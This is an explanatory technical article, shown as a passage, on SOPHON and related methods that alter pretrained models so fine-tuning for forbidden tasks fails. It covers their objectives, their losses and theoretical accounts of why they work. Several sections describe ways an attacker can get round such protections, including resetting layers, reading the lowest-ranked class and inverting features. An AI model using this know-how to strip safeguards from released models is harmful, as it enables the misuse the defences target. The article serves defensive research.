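# Defending pretrained models against unauthorised fine-tuning: SOPHON and the attacks on it

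## What fine-tuning is and why a developer might want to block it

A pretrained model is a neural network that its developer has trained on a large, general dataset and that other people reuse as the starting point for their own tasks. Fine-tuning means training such a model further, on a smaller dataset, for a new task. Many developers publish their pretrained models in full. Anyone can then download one and fine-tune it, and the developer has no say in the task they choose.

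*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for developers to keep some control over how others fine-tune a released model. The developer alters the model before release, aiming to preserve its original skill while making fine-tuning for a chosen forbidden purpose fail or take as much effort as training a model from scratch. This goal is called non-fine-tunable learning. The method is named after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technology on Earth in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. SOPHON belongs to a family of methods called model immunization, which change a model's weights before release to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective.

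### How a network learns

A neural network uses layers of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten kinds of object. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, often millions or billions of them, which hold everything the network has learned. Someone who has the weights and knows the network's layout can run, copy and change the model.

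Training sets the weights using the loss, which measures how wrong the network currently is. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class, averaged over the examples. The loss is about 0.1 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Calculus gives, for every weight at once, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest (the gradient), and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

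θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A very small learning rate makes training slow, and a very large one makes it overshoot. Each step normally uses a batch of examples, perhaps a few hundred, and one full pass through the dataset is an epoch. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps, and the formula above is the simplest one. Momentum carries over part of the previous steps, and Adam, a very common choice, adapts the step size for each weight separately. After release, the attacker chooses the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and optimiser, and a defence that holds under one optimiser may not hold under another.

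Since each step depends only on the slope at the current weights, it matters a great deal where training begins. Training from scratch begins at random weights. Fine-tuning begins at weights that already pick out edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for recognising almost anything. The textbook chapter *Fine-Tuning* has a small worked example: a network that must tell hot dogs from other food after five epochs on 2,000 images. Starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than ten million labelled pictures, it classifies 91.9% of the test images correctly. The same network from scratch manages 84.3%. (ImageNet happens to include a hot dog category, so the comparison flatters pretraining a little.)

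The gap in SOPHON's own setting is wider. Deng and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on ten easy ImageNet classes, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and compared it with a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. After one epoch the network trained from scratch was ahead, at 49.1% accuracy against 42.8%. By the fifth epoch the fine-tuned model led by 78.5% to 59.5%, and after twenty by 84.8% to 62.7%. The developer's pretraining gives an attacker that 22-point advantage, which a defence like SOPHON tries to remove.

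### Ways to fine-tune

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. A classifier's last layer produces one output for each class of the old task, but the new task has different classes. The user can keep that layer and retrain it with the rest of the network, or re-initialise it by replacing its weights with new random numbers. After re-initialising it, the user can train the whole network, or freeze everything else and train only the new layer.

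These options differ a good deal in how well they work. Deng and colleagues reached 85.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after twenty epochs by re-initialising the last layer and training all the layers, about the same as full fine-tuning with the old last layer in place. Training only the new last layer gave 44.5%, well below training from scratch. A last layer can only recombine the features that the frozen layers supply, and features learned from ten ImageNet classes were evidently a poor fit for the new pictures. A defence that spoils the features is therefore enough to stop someone who trains only the last layer, but someone who trains all the layers may be able to repair them.

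A fourth option, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), has become popular with large models. Researchers at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. It leaves the main weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. Where a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million weights, while LoRA with thin matrices of width eight adjusts 16,000. This puts fine-tuning large models within reach of people with modest hardware, including people the developer would rather keep out.

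### The attacker and the defender

Deng and colleagues are concerned about misuse of the two kinds of model they protect, classifiers and image generators. People can adapt classifiers to infer sensitive facts about a person, such as sexual orientation, or to sort photographs of faces by race. They can adapt image generators to produce sexually explicit, violent or political pictures.

Developers have other ways to prevent this, but Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, found that none is reliable once the weights are out. Licences restrain only people who respect them or can be taken to court. Gated access failed for Meta's language model Llama, whose weights leaked online. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter for offensive pictures, which a user can remove by deleting a few lines of code. Determined fine-tuning also undoes training meant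 to make a model behave well. For example, somebody fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from the forum 4chan, many of them hateful, and released it on the same forum. Keeping the weights private and serving the model over the internet works better, but then the model is no longer open, and the restriction stops helping once someone else releases an equally good model. Henderson and colleagues concluded that a last layer of defence should be built into the weights themselves.

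The attacker has the advantage because the defender can act only once, before releasing the model. The defender can change the model in any way, and has data from the original domain (the task on which the model must go on working well) and some sample data from the restricted domain (the task on which it should stay useless). The attacker then has the weights and no time limit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that the attacker chooses the restricted-domain data and may alter it, chooses the whole training method, and may change the released weights before training starts. The defender knows none of these choices in advance. In SOPHON's threat model, the attacker may also know that the model is protected and try to neutralise the protection.

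Deng and colleagues set two requirements for a successful defence. The first is intactness, meaning that performance in the original domain stays about where it was. The second is poor performance in the restricted domain, both on release and after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues add benign adaptability, the ability of honest users to fine-tune the protected model for permitted tasks. This requirement matters because most people download a pretrained model in order to fine-tune it, so a protection that blocked all fine-tuning would defeat the purpose of publishing the weights.

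Any such defence also has a limit, because an attacker who fails to fine-tune the protected model can discard its weights and train a new network from scratch on the same restricted data. Deng and colleagues treat this as the attacker's worst case and compare results against it. Once fine-tuning the protected model does no better than training from scratch, making the model even worse gains nothing. They count a result between training from scratch and fine-tuning the unprotected model as a partial success for the attacker. Protection is therefore less valuable for tasks that a network with random weights can learn from a little data, since the pretrained model gives the attacker little help with them.

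### Non-transferable learning

The first of SOPHON's two main precursors set out to solve a different problem. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted owners to be able to prove that a model was theirs and to control what data it works on. One of their examples is a company that trains a recommendation system on adults and wants it to fail for teenagers. Their method trains a model to do well in one domain and badly in another. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, a survey of the field, give the general form. Training looks for the weights θ that minimise

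L_original(θ) − λ · L_restricted(θ)

The first term is the ordinary loss in the original domain. The second is the loss in the restricted domain, and training increases it because of the minus sign. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

In the formula as written, the restricted loss has no upper limit, because a classifier can always become more confidently wrong, so it could grow until it outweighed the original task. Wang and colleagues therefore capped this term, and the method then worked as intended. A network trained on handwritten digits with varied backgrounds would normally classify plain handwritten digits with 97.0% accuracy. After non-transferable learning, its accuracy on plain digits was 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while its accuracy on digits with varied backgrounds fell only from 91.3% to 89.2%.

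However, the formula doesn't account for an attacker who continues training the model. Both losses are computed at θ, the released weights, but the attacker cares about the loss after a few hundred or a few thousand more training steps. Non-transferable learning makes the restricted loss high at θ without constraining its slope. If the loss falls steeply from there to a low value, fine-tuning can easily reduce it.

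Wang and colleagues recognised part of this problem, noting that the capped formula might change only the final classifying layer and leave the features beneath it intact, so that a few labelled examples would restore the lost skill. They therefore multiplied the restricted loss by a statistical distance between the features the network computes for the two domains, to drive those features apart. This extends the damage deeper into the network. But the distance is also a property of the released weights, and when Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a non-transferable model, the restricted skill came back.

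### Self-destructing models

Henderson and colleagues put the attacker's training into the objective. Their name for the goal is task blocking, and Li and colleagues trace the present line of work on immunization back to it. Its definition has training from scratch built in. For an attacker with n examples of the harmful task, the advantage that a pretrained model provides is

E(θ) = max_f M(f(θ, D_n)) − max_f M(f(θ_r, D_n))

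where D_n is the attacker's data, f is a way of fine-tuning, M is the performance that results and θ_r is a set of random weights. The two maxima mean that the attacker tries many ways of training, from both starting points, and keeps the best result from each. Blocking succeeds when E is zero or less. This version counts the cost of data. Henderson and colleagues also defined one for the cost of computing, for attackers with plenty of examples, but did not test it.

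To reach that goal they used a simulated attacker, that is, fine-tuning runs which the defender carries out while building the protection. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring, starts each round from the current weights θ and fine-tunes a copy on the harmful task for K steps, which gives a trail of weights θ_1, θ_2 and so on up to θ_K. It then adjusts the starting point θ to lower

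L_desired(θ) − (1/K) · Σ L_harmful(θ_k)

SOPHON makes a small formal change to the non-transferable objective. It averages the loss on the harmful task over the model weights an attacker would reach by fine-tuning, instead of using the loss at the starting weights. The defender also optimises the simulated attacker's prediction layer and learning rate to make the attack as strong as possible.

The experiment was deliberately small, using BERT-tiny, a miniature version of the language model BERT, and a collection of professional biographies labelled with each subject's profession and gender. The aim was to keep the model good at recognising professions while making it useless for recognising gender. The first attempt ran into the limit described above. With pronouns left in the text, a network with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from just ten examples, so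 there was hardly any pretraining advantage to remove. The researchers replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their" and started again.

The test favoured the attacker, who had 50 attempts for each dataset, could vary the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of frozen layers, and could pick the best attempt using the evaluation data itself. Over six repetitions, the attacker did almost exactly as well with the blocked model as with random weights, whatever the amount of data. The blocked model still classified professions well. An older technique, which strips the unwanted information from the released features but simulates no fine-tuning, made no visible difference once the attacker had fine-tuned. Perhaps the most encouraging finding was that simulating sixteen fine-tuning steps was enough to bring the attacker close to the random level, even though the attacker trained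 for up to a thousand.

The experiment still covered only one tiny model and one pair of tasks. The defender's training included the profession task, so the good result there is weak evidence that honest users could fine-tune the model for something new. Henderson and colleagues left that question open, along with how the defence would fare against stronger attackers. Every attacker they tried used ordinary fine-tuning, which is similar to what the defence had been trained against, and they proposed testing small added modules, the family that includes LoRA, next. They expected attackers to find ways around some of these defences, for example by resetting parts of the network to escape the trap, though this would lose some of the pretraining that made the model worth taking.

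## How SOPHON trains a model to resist fine-tuning

SOPHON keeps the simulated-attacker scheme of Henderson and colleagues. Deng and colleagues applied it to image classifiers with up to 54 million weights and to an image generator. Most of their additions address two practical problems. The scheme's exact gradient takes a lot of computation, and training tends to diverge when it aims to increase a loss.

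### The goals and the objective

Write f_0 for the original model, f_θ for the protected one and φ for some way of fine-tuning, so that φ(f_θ) is the model an attacker ends up with. L is the loss. E_S means the average over examples from the original domain, and E_A the average over examples from the restricted domain. Deng and colleagues set three goals:

Intactness: E_S L(f_θ) ≈ E_S L(f_0)

Non-transferability: E_A L(f_θ) ≫ E_A L(φ(f_0))

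Non-fine-tunability: E_A L(φ(f_θ)) ≫ E_A L(φ(f_0))

The last two goals are both measured against the loss an attacker would reach by fine-tuning the unprotected model. The protected model's loss must be much higher than that on release (non-transferability) and still much higher after the attacker has fine-tuned it (non-fine-tunability). Non-transferability is a special case of non-fine-tunability in which the attacker's fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged.

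This standard is easier to meet than the goal of making fine-tuning take as much effort as training from scratch. An attacker who fine-tuned a protected CIFAR-10 classifier to 70% accuracy would be well below the 84.8% that the unprotected one reaches, but still seven points above what they would get by starting from random weights.

Deng and colleagues first wrote the problem with a hard limit: make the restricted loss after fine-tuning as large as possible, while the loss in the original domain rises by less than a fixed tolerance. Only increases counted towards the limit, so an improvement on some pictures could not pay for damage on others. Limits of this kind are hard to enforce when training a neural network, so they replaced the limit with a price. SOPHON looks for weights θ that minimise

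−E_{A,Φ} L(φ(f_θ)) + μ · E_S L(f_θ)

Φ is a set of fine-tuning methods, and the first term averages the loss over these methods and over restricted examples. The minus sign means that minimising the whole expression pushes this loss up. The second term is the ordinary loss in the original domain, weighted by μ.

The first term is an average, whereas Henderson and colleagues defined blocking by the attacker's best method. A real attacker needs only one method that works, but a model that completely blocked nine methods and failed against a tenth would still score well on the average. The objective also has no term for benign adaptability, since its second term preserves only the model's original skill at release.

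*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes defences of this type as mini-max problems aimed at specific harmful domains. In a mini-max problem, one side minimises what the other maximises. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which the developer may assume nothing about the user's data, aims or training method. SOPHON does not meet this standard because the developer has to name the restricted domain in advance and collect samples from it.

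### One round of training

No formula gives L(φ(f_θ)), because φ is itself a whole training run. Deng and colleagues also knew of no quick measurement on the released weights that reliably predicts how a model will perform after fine-tuning. So SOPHON runs the fine-tuning and measures what comes out. One round goes like this:

1. Pick a fine-tuning recipe φ_i at random, along with K training batches and K test batches from the restricted domain.
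2. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for K steps on the training batches. After each step, measure the copy's error on a test batch.
3. Repeat for N recipes, always starting from θ, and add up all the errors.
4. Discard the copies and move θ in the direction that makes the total worse for the attacker.
5. Take a batch from the original domain and make an ordinary training step on it, to repair the damage.

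The total in step 3 is

L_FTS = Σ_i Σ_k γ_{i,k} · L_α(θ_{i,k})

where θ_{i,k} are the weights of copy i after k steps, L_α is the loss that scores it on the test batch, and γ_{i,k} is a weight for that moment. FTS stands for fine-tuning suppression, Deng and colleagues' name for the first four steps. They call the repair step normal training reinforcement.

SOPHON tests each copy on different batches from those it was trained on, because an attacker wants a model that works on new pictures, not one that has only memorised its training batch. It adds up the errors over all K steps, instead of taking only the last, because the attacker can stop at any point and keep the best model so far. The sum starts after the first step, so SOPHON never scores the released weights directly. But a copy is still nearly identical to the released model after one small step, so making the copy perform poorly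 more or less ensures that the released model does too.

(Readers who consult the paper will find the attacker's own training written there as a maximisation of the loss. This must be a slip for minimisation, since the simulated attacker is trying to learn the task.)

The recipes in Φ are meant to be strong. Every simulated attacker updates the whole network with the Adam optimiser. Some start from the complete protected model, and others start from the model without its final layer. The learning rate is one of five values from 0.000001 to 0.01, each ten times the one before, and the batch size is 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250.

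By default, K is 50 and training runs for 800 rounds, each with one suppression step and one repair step. Deng and colleagues used three Nvidia A100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and ran one simulated attacker on each processor in every suppression step. Training therefore simulates 2,400 attackers, which take 120,000 fine-tuning steps in total. A typical attack in their tests lasted 5,000 steps, so building the defence takes about as many fine-tuning steps as 24 attacks.

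SOPHON simulates each attack for 50 steps, as a loose approximation of the point where fine-tuning settles. The attackers in the paper's own tests fine-tuned for twenty epochs of 250 steps each, so a simulated attack ends a fifth of the way through the first epoch.

Random sampling also makes the simulated attackers more varied but somewhat weaker, because SOPHON does not tune their learning rate, whereas Henderson and colleagues did. The five learning rates span a factor of 10,000. When Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON, they judged the smallest too small for efficient training and the largest usually too large for fine-tuning. Those tests used a different optimiser by default, so the comparison is rough. Still, a fair share of the simulated attackers are probably too weak to show whether a model is well protected.

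The coefficient μ from the objective does not appear in the algorithm. The balance between suppression and repair depends instead on their learning rates, by default 0.0003 for suppression and 0.0005 for repair, and on how many steps of each kind a round contains. This balance seems to need adjusting case by case. In the example commands published with Deng and colleagues' code, one version of the classifier defence apparently makes five repair steps per round instead of one. The command for the image generator sets the repair rate to forty times the suppression rate and apparently specifies ten repair steps.

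### The debt to meta-learning

The idea of training a model on the results of its own fine-tuning comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). Its method, MAML, has the opposite aim to SOPHON's. It looks for starting weights, θ, from which a network can learn a new task in a few steps from a few examples. For each task in a batch, MAML starts from θ and takes one or more gradient steps. It then measures the loss on fresh examples from each task and adjusts θ to lower the total.

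In one MAML experiment, each task was to reproduce a different sine wave. A network trained with MAML could recover a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it could fill in the other half, so it had evidently learned that the curves repeat. An ordinary pretrained network fine-tuned on the same points could not do this.

SOPHON reverses the sign of MAML's objective. It also samples many ways of learning a single restricted domain, whereas Finn and colleagues sampled many tasks and used one way of learning them. Deng and colleagues argue that inverting MAML would not be enough, because the inverted method damages the model's original skill, faces attackers who adapt to it and is unstable to train.

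Finn and colleagues used MAML to train a sine-wave network to do well after a single gradient step, and it went on improving with further steps. This property doesn't carry over to SOPHON, because further gradient descent works against the defender. Resistance over 50 steps is therefore much weaker evidence about step 5,000. Later theoretical work examined whether the mathematics gives any reason to expect lasting protection.

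### The gradient through a gradient

Step 4 of the algorithm needs to know how a small change in the starting weights θ would change the error of the copies. Consider a single fine-tuning step with learning rate η. The copy's weights are

θ' = θ − η · ∇L_R(θ)

where L_R is the loss on the training batch. A change in θ affects θ' in two ways. It shifts the starting point, and it changes the gradient at that point and so the direction of the step. By the chain rule, the gradient of the test loss L_T with respect to θ is

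(I − η · H) · ∇L_T(θ')

I is the identity matrix, and H is the Hessian of L_R, the table of second derivatives showing how each component of the gradient changes with each weight. With K steps, there are K such factors to multiply.

For a network with 54 million weights, H would have nearly three quadrillion entries, too many to write out. Software can compute the product of H with a vector directly, but this requires an extra backward pass through the network for every step and a record of the whole path. SOPHON instead uses the first-order shortcut, which drops the factors and uses ∇L_T(θ') as it is. At each of the 50 points along the copy's path, the defender computes which way to move the copy to make it worse, then applies all those moves to θ as though they had been computed at θ.

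The shortcut has worked well before. Finn and colleagues compared it with the exact gradient on MiniImagenet, a standard test in which a network must tell apart five new kinds of object. With one example per class, accuracy was 48.1% with the shortcut and 48.7% with the exact gradient; with five examples, it was 63.2% and 63.1%. The shortcut made the computation about a third faster. They suggested that networks like theirs are locally almost linear, which would make the second derivatives close to zero, so ignoring them would lose little.

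The shortcut's error may affect SOPHON more than this suggests. The error is a bias, so it doesn't average out over more data or more rounds. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes it as irreducible. It can also build up with the number of steps, as a simple example shows. If the restricted loss is ½a(θ − c)², with curvature a and its minimum at c, each fine-tuning step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. After K steps, moving the starting point by one unit moves the end point by only (1 − ηa)^K units. The exact gradient includes this factor, but the shortcut omits it.

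With K = 50 and ηa = 0.01, the factor is 0.61, so the shortcut overstates the effect of a change by about two thirds. With ηa = 0.1, the factor is 0.005, and the shortcut overstates the effect by a factor of almost 200. A real network has directions of both low and high curvature. The shortcut exaggerates the value of damage most in the steeply curved directions, where fine-tuning repairs damage fastest. An exact gradient would steer the defender away from those directions.

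An expansion for small steps shows what else goes missing. Let g_1 and H_1 be the gradient and Hessian at θ for the training batch, and g_2 and H_2 those for the test batch. After one fine-tuning step the two versions of the gradient are approximately

shortcut: g_2 − η · H_2 g_1

exact: g_2 − η · H_2 g_1 − η · H_1 g_2

The term g_2 is the plain gradient at the released weights. Reversing its sign makes the model worse before any fine-tuning, which is all that non-transferable learning does. The other terms concern fine-tuning. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) explains that in ordinary meta-learning they make the gradients from different batches agree more closely, so that a step which helps with one batch also helps with the others. SOPHON reverses these terms too, making the gradients agree less, so that what an attacker gains on one batch of pictures helps less with the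 next.

If both batches use the same loss, the two Hessian terms are equal on average, and the shortcut keeps half of the part that resists fine-tuning. Half is only a rough estimate for SOPHON, because it scores its copies with a different loss from the one they train on. The expansion is also unreliable over 50 steps at a high learning rate. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may reduce the algorithm's accuracy. They did not compare it with the exact version, and they list a better approximation as future work.

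### Why raising the ordinary loss fails

Deng and colleagues tried scoring the copies with cross-entropy, the loss that classifiers normally train on, and adjusting θ to raise it. Training kept breaking down because of the last step of the classifier's arithmetic.

A classifier first computes a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each of its C classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

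ŷ_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Raising one score raises its own probability at the expense of the others. The derivative of ŷ_i with respect to its own score is ŷ_i(1 − ŷ_i), and the derivative of any other ŷ_j with respect to z_i is −ŷ_i ŷ_j. Put these into the cross-entropy loss and nearly everything cancels. The gradient with respect to z_i is

ŷ_i − y_i

where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. It is simply the prediction minus the label.

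This works well in ordinary training, because the gradient shrinks towards zero as the predictions approach the labels, so the steps get smaller and the network settles. When the goal is to raise the loss, the gradient grows as the predictions get worse, so each successful step makes the next one larger. The gradient on the correct class's score approaches a size of 1 and stays there, and since cross-entropy has no upper limit, training never settles. The gradient on each weight is this number multiplied by quantities from other layers, which can also grow as the weights grow.

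Cross-entropy has a second drawback, which the paper does not discuss. L_FTS adds up errors from many copies at many moments, and the largest gradients come from copies that are already failing badly, while the smallest come from copies that have learned the forbidden task well. The defender would therefore put most of the effort into stopping attackers who are no threat.

### Losses that come to rest

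Deng and colleagues designed replacement losses whose gradients shrink as the model gets worse at the restricted task. The defender minimises these losses instead of maximising them, so the update in step 4 changes sign.

The inverse cross-entropy loss, for an example whose correct class is class 1, is

−log(1 − ŷ_1)

The loss is large when the model gives the correct class a high probability and falls to zero as that probability does. Its derivative with respect to ŷ_1 is 1/(1 − ŷ_1). Multiplying by the softmax derivatives gives a gradient of ŷ_1 on the correct class's score and −ŷ_i ŷ_1/(1 − ŷ_1) on each of the others. All of these vanish as ŷ_1 goes to zero. The gradient is therefore strongest when a simulated attacker has succeeded, which is where cross-entropy's gradient is weakest, and it disappears once the attacker has failed.

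The other replacement for classifiers ignores the correct answer. It measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the uniform distribution and the model's prediction:

−(1/C) · Σ_j log(C · ŷ_j)

This loss is zero when the model gives every class the same probability, 1/C, and positive otherwise. Its gradient on z_i is ŷ_i − 1/C, which is the cross-entropy gradient with the label replaced by 1/C. Minimising the loss is therefore ordinary classifier training towards the useless answer "all classes are equally likely", and it converges for the same reason that ordinary training does.

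A case with three classes, where class 1 is correct, shows the difference. At first the model gives the classes probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. After some suppression it gives 0.01, 0.66 and 0.33. The gradients on the three scores are:

| Loss | At 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | At 0.01, 0.66, 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.99, 0.66, 0.33 |
| Inverse cross-entropy | 0.70, −0.47, −0.23 | 0.01, −0.007, −0.003 |
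| Divergence from uniform | 0.37, −0.13, −0.23 | −0.32, 0.33, −0.003 |

Between the first and second sets of predictions, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the correct class's score more than triples in size, from 0.30 to 0.99. The inverse loss's gradient shrinks from 0.70 to 0.01, so training nearly stops. The uniform loss also penalises the second set of predictions. Its gradient changes sign, so the next step would raise the correct class's probability back towards a third.

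That last difference matters in practice because a model that always gives the correct class the lowest probability still has the restricted skill. Anyone who knows this can get the right answer by picking the class it ranks lowest. A uniform prediction gives no such clue, since every class has the same probability. Henderson and colleagues had noticed the problem with two classes, where driving the loss up can simply swap the labels. They guarded against it by letting the simulated attacker rescale the model's scores in the best possible way, including by negative factors, before measuring the loss. SOPHON has no such step, and its inverse loss directly favours giving the correct class the lowest probability. In some of Deng and colleagues' ten-class tests, accuracy early in fine-tuning was about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A network can hardly be that wrong unless it can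 still tell the classes apart.

### What each loss blocks

The inverse loss needs the correct label for every restricted picture, and it targets only the task those labels define. Deng and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to prevent racial profiling from photographs of faces. If the faces are labelled by race, the inverse loss suppresses classification by race and can leave intact other uses of the same pictures, such as identifying gender. The uniform loss needs only the pictures, and Deng and colleagues expect it to suppress every classification task on them. It suits a developer who wants the model to be useless on faces altogether.

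Both claims come from the form of the losses, and no experiment in the paper tests two tasks on the same images. There are reasons to be cautious about both. Features that help to recognise race may well help to recognise gender, in which case spoiling one task would hurt the other. The uniform loss uses no labels, but the simulated attackers do, because they are learning one particular classification task. Protection against a different task on the same faces would have to generalise from that one.

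### The loss for image generators

The image generators in SOPHON's tests are diffusion models. A developer trains one by adding random noise to pictures and having the network predict that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The usual training loss is the squared difference between the true noise ε and the predicted noise ε̂, and its gradient with respect to the prediction is 2(ε̂ − ε).

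Raising this loss goes wrong in the same way as raising cross-entropy, only more so. The gradient grows in proportion to the error, with no ceiling at all. Deng and colleagues replaced it with what they call the denial-of-service loss, after the type of cyberattack that makes a system unusable:

‖ε̂‖²

This loss is the squared size of the predicted noise. Minimising it drives the prediction to zero, and the gradient, 2ε̂, shrinks along with it. A network that predicts no noise removes none, so a noisy image of a face stays noisy. The loss uses images from the restricted domain, but not labels or the true noise.

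A network that always predicts zero noise has a mean squared error of 1, because the added noise has an average square of 1. Deng and colleagues' protected generator came very close to this, with an error of 0.990 on faces at release. The unprotected generator's error was 0.477.

### How stable the losses were

Deng and colleagues plotted each loss during training. For cross-entropy, they show five failed runs. In some, the loss became "not a number", the value a computer returns when a calculation has no valid result. In others, it jumped abruptly and diverged, and the resulting models performed poorly. The inverse and uniform losses both ran for 4,000 iterations with fluctuations that shrank over time. The researchers saw no instability in more than 200 uses of these two losses.

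The generator showed the same pattern. Three failed runs with the squared-error loss produced NaN values and, in one case, several sudden drops to zero. The denial-of-service loss stayed stable for 5,000 iterations.

Two hundred uses without a failure is good evidence that the new losses are stable. The evidence that the old ones are unstable is weaker, because Deng and colleagues selected failures and did not report how many cross-entropy runs succeeded. Raising the ordinary loss doesn't always fail. Henderson and colleagues did it on their miniature language model and got a working defence, and Wang and colleagues kept non-transferable learning stable by capping the restricted term. Deng and colleagues did not try a cap or compare how well the inverse and uniform losses protect a model, so a developer can choose between the two only by their differences in labels and scope.

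## Theoretical accounts of why fine-tuning slows down

The shrinking gradients of SOPHON's replacement losses explain why the defender's training is stable. For the real attacker's training, Deng and colleagues propose that SOPHON leaves the model in a hard-to-escape local optimum of the restricted task. They infer this from accuracy that stays low even after 20,000 fine-tuning steps, and offer no similar derivation.

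A local optimum is a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss, although much better weights exist further away. The gradient there is zero, so gradient descent stops. Low accuracy is weak evidence of a local optimum, because the weights could instead lie on a plateau, where the loss barely changes in any direction, or in a long, narrow valley that the optimiser descends very slowly. An attacker can get down a slow valley by training for longer, but cannot escape a true local optimum that way.

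Whatever stops a protected model from learning must lie in how its scores depend on its weights, because the attacker's loss, ordinary cross-entropy, still has a large gradient with respect to the scores. If the model gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, the gradient for the correct class's score is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, close to its maximum magnitude of 1. The defender's gradients do shrink, but they come from a different loss, so they don't explain the attacker's difficulty.

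One possible explanation is that the network computes the same features for every picture. Each cat picture then pushes the last layer towards answering "cat" to everything, each dog picture towards "dog", and over a balanced dataset the pushes cancel. Some of Deng and colleagues' results would fit this. After one epoch, three ways of fine-tuning the protected classifier all left its accuracy at 10.0%, with no variation over five repeats. A ten-class classifier scores exactly 10% when it gives every test picture the same answer. Such a model would be on a plateau rather than in a local optimum, since a small change that made the features differ would allow some progress.

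Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, doubt that local optima make a good defence. They cite mathematical models of deep networks in which bad local optima are rare and may not always exist, and results showing that finding one can take an impractical amount of computing. Training methods that add random noise can also escape bad local optima. These results make the conjecture less likely but don't rule it out, because they describe networks in general, whereas SOPHON deliberately searches for bad weights.

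### The condition-number account

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, explain slow fine-tuning by the shape of the valley. The loss usually curves more sharply in some directions than in others. The largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, σ_max and σ_min, measure the sharpest and gentlest curvature, and the condition number is their ratio:

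κ = σ_max / σ_min

A round bowl has a condition number of 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large one. Take a loss with two weights, x and y:

L(x, y) = ½(x² + 10y²)

The loss ½(x² + 10y²) has a condition number of 10 and its minimum at zero. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 10η. If η is above 0.2, y overshoots by more each time and training diverges, so the steep direction limits how fast x can move. The best fixed learning rate is η = 2/11, which multiplies the size of both errors by 9/11 at each step. Cutting the error a hundredfold then takes about 23 steps.

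Replacing the 10 with 1,000 lowers the best learning rate to 2/1,001. Each step then removes only 0.2% of the error, so the same hundredfold cut takes about 2,300 steps. In general, the best fixed learning rate multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) at each step, so for large κ the number of steps grows almost in proportion to κ.

Zheng and colleagues use the condition number to define an immunized model. Their attacker freezes the network and trains only a new last layer. In the case they analyse, the network is a single square matrix θ that multiplies the input, and the loss is squared error. The Hessian for the last layer is then θᵀKθ, where K summarises how the inputs vary. An immunized θ makes the condition number for the harmful task much larger than it would be if the attacker trained on the raw inputs, without a pretrained model. It must not raise the condition number for the original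 task, and the model must still do that task about as well as before.

Whether such a θ exists depends on the data. Suppose each picture consists of two numbers, and K has entries 10 and 1 for the harmful pictures and 1 and 10 for the original ones. Both condition numbers start at 10. Stretching the first number by a factor of √10 changes the harmful entries to 100 and 1 and the original entries to 10 and 10, so the harmful condition number rises to 100 and the original one falls to 1. If the two sets of pictures varied in the same way, any stretch would change both condition numbers equally, and no θ could immunize the model.

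The Hessian contains no labels, so slowing one task on a set of pictures slows every task on them, including harmless ones. If θ is invertible, the features still hold all the information in the raw inputs. An attacker who solves for the last layer exactly, as the squared-error loss allows, or who first multiplies the features by the inverse of θ, can therefore do as well as with the raw inputs. In this setting, immunization slows gradient descent but does not make the harmful task less learnable.

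The method, which Li and colleagues label CONDNUM, adds two terms to the ordinary training loss. One pushes the smallest singular value of the harmful Hessian further below the average, and the other pulls the largest singular value of the original Hessian towards the average. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on either term alone moves its condition number in the intended direction. They note that the guarantees may not hold when training combines both terms with the ordinary loss.

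On a small regression problem using house prices, the method made the condition number of the harmful task 19 times larger and that of the original task 19 times smaller. Zheng and colleagues divide one change by the other to report a relative immunization ratio of 356, but only the 19-fold increase on the harmful task affects an attacker.

The effect was mostly smaller on deep networks, which the theory doesn't cover. For ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, the harmful condition number rose 2.4-fold when the task was to tell car models apart and 3.3-fold when it was to guess which country a photograph came from. For a vision transformer the increases were 7.9-fold and 21-fold. If the rule from the quadratic example carried over, the attacker would need between about 2 and 21 times as many steps. The modest protection against the car task lowered ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from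 68.2% to 62.4%, though the transformer's accuracy rose slightly.

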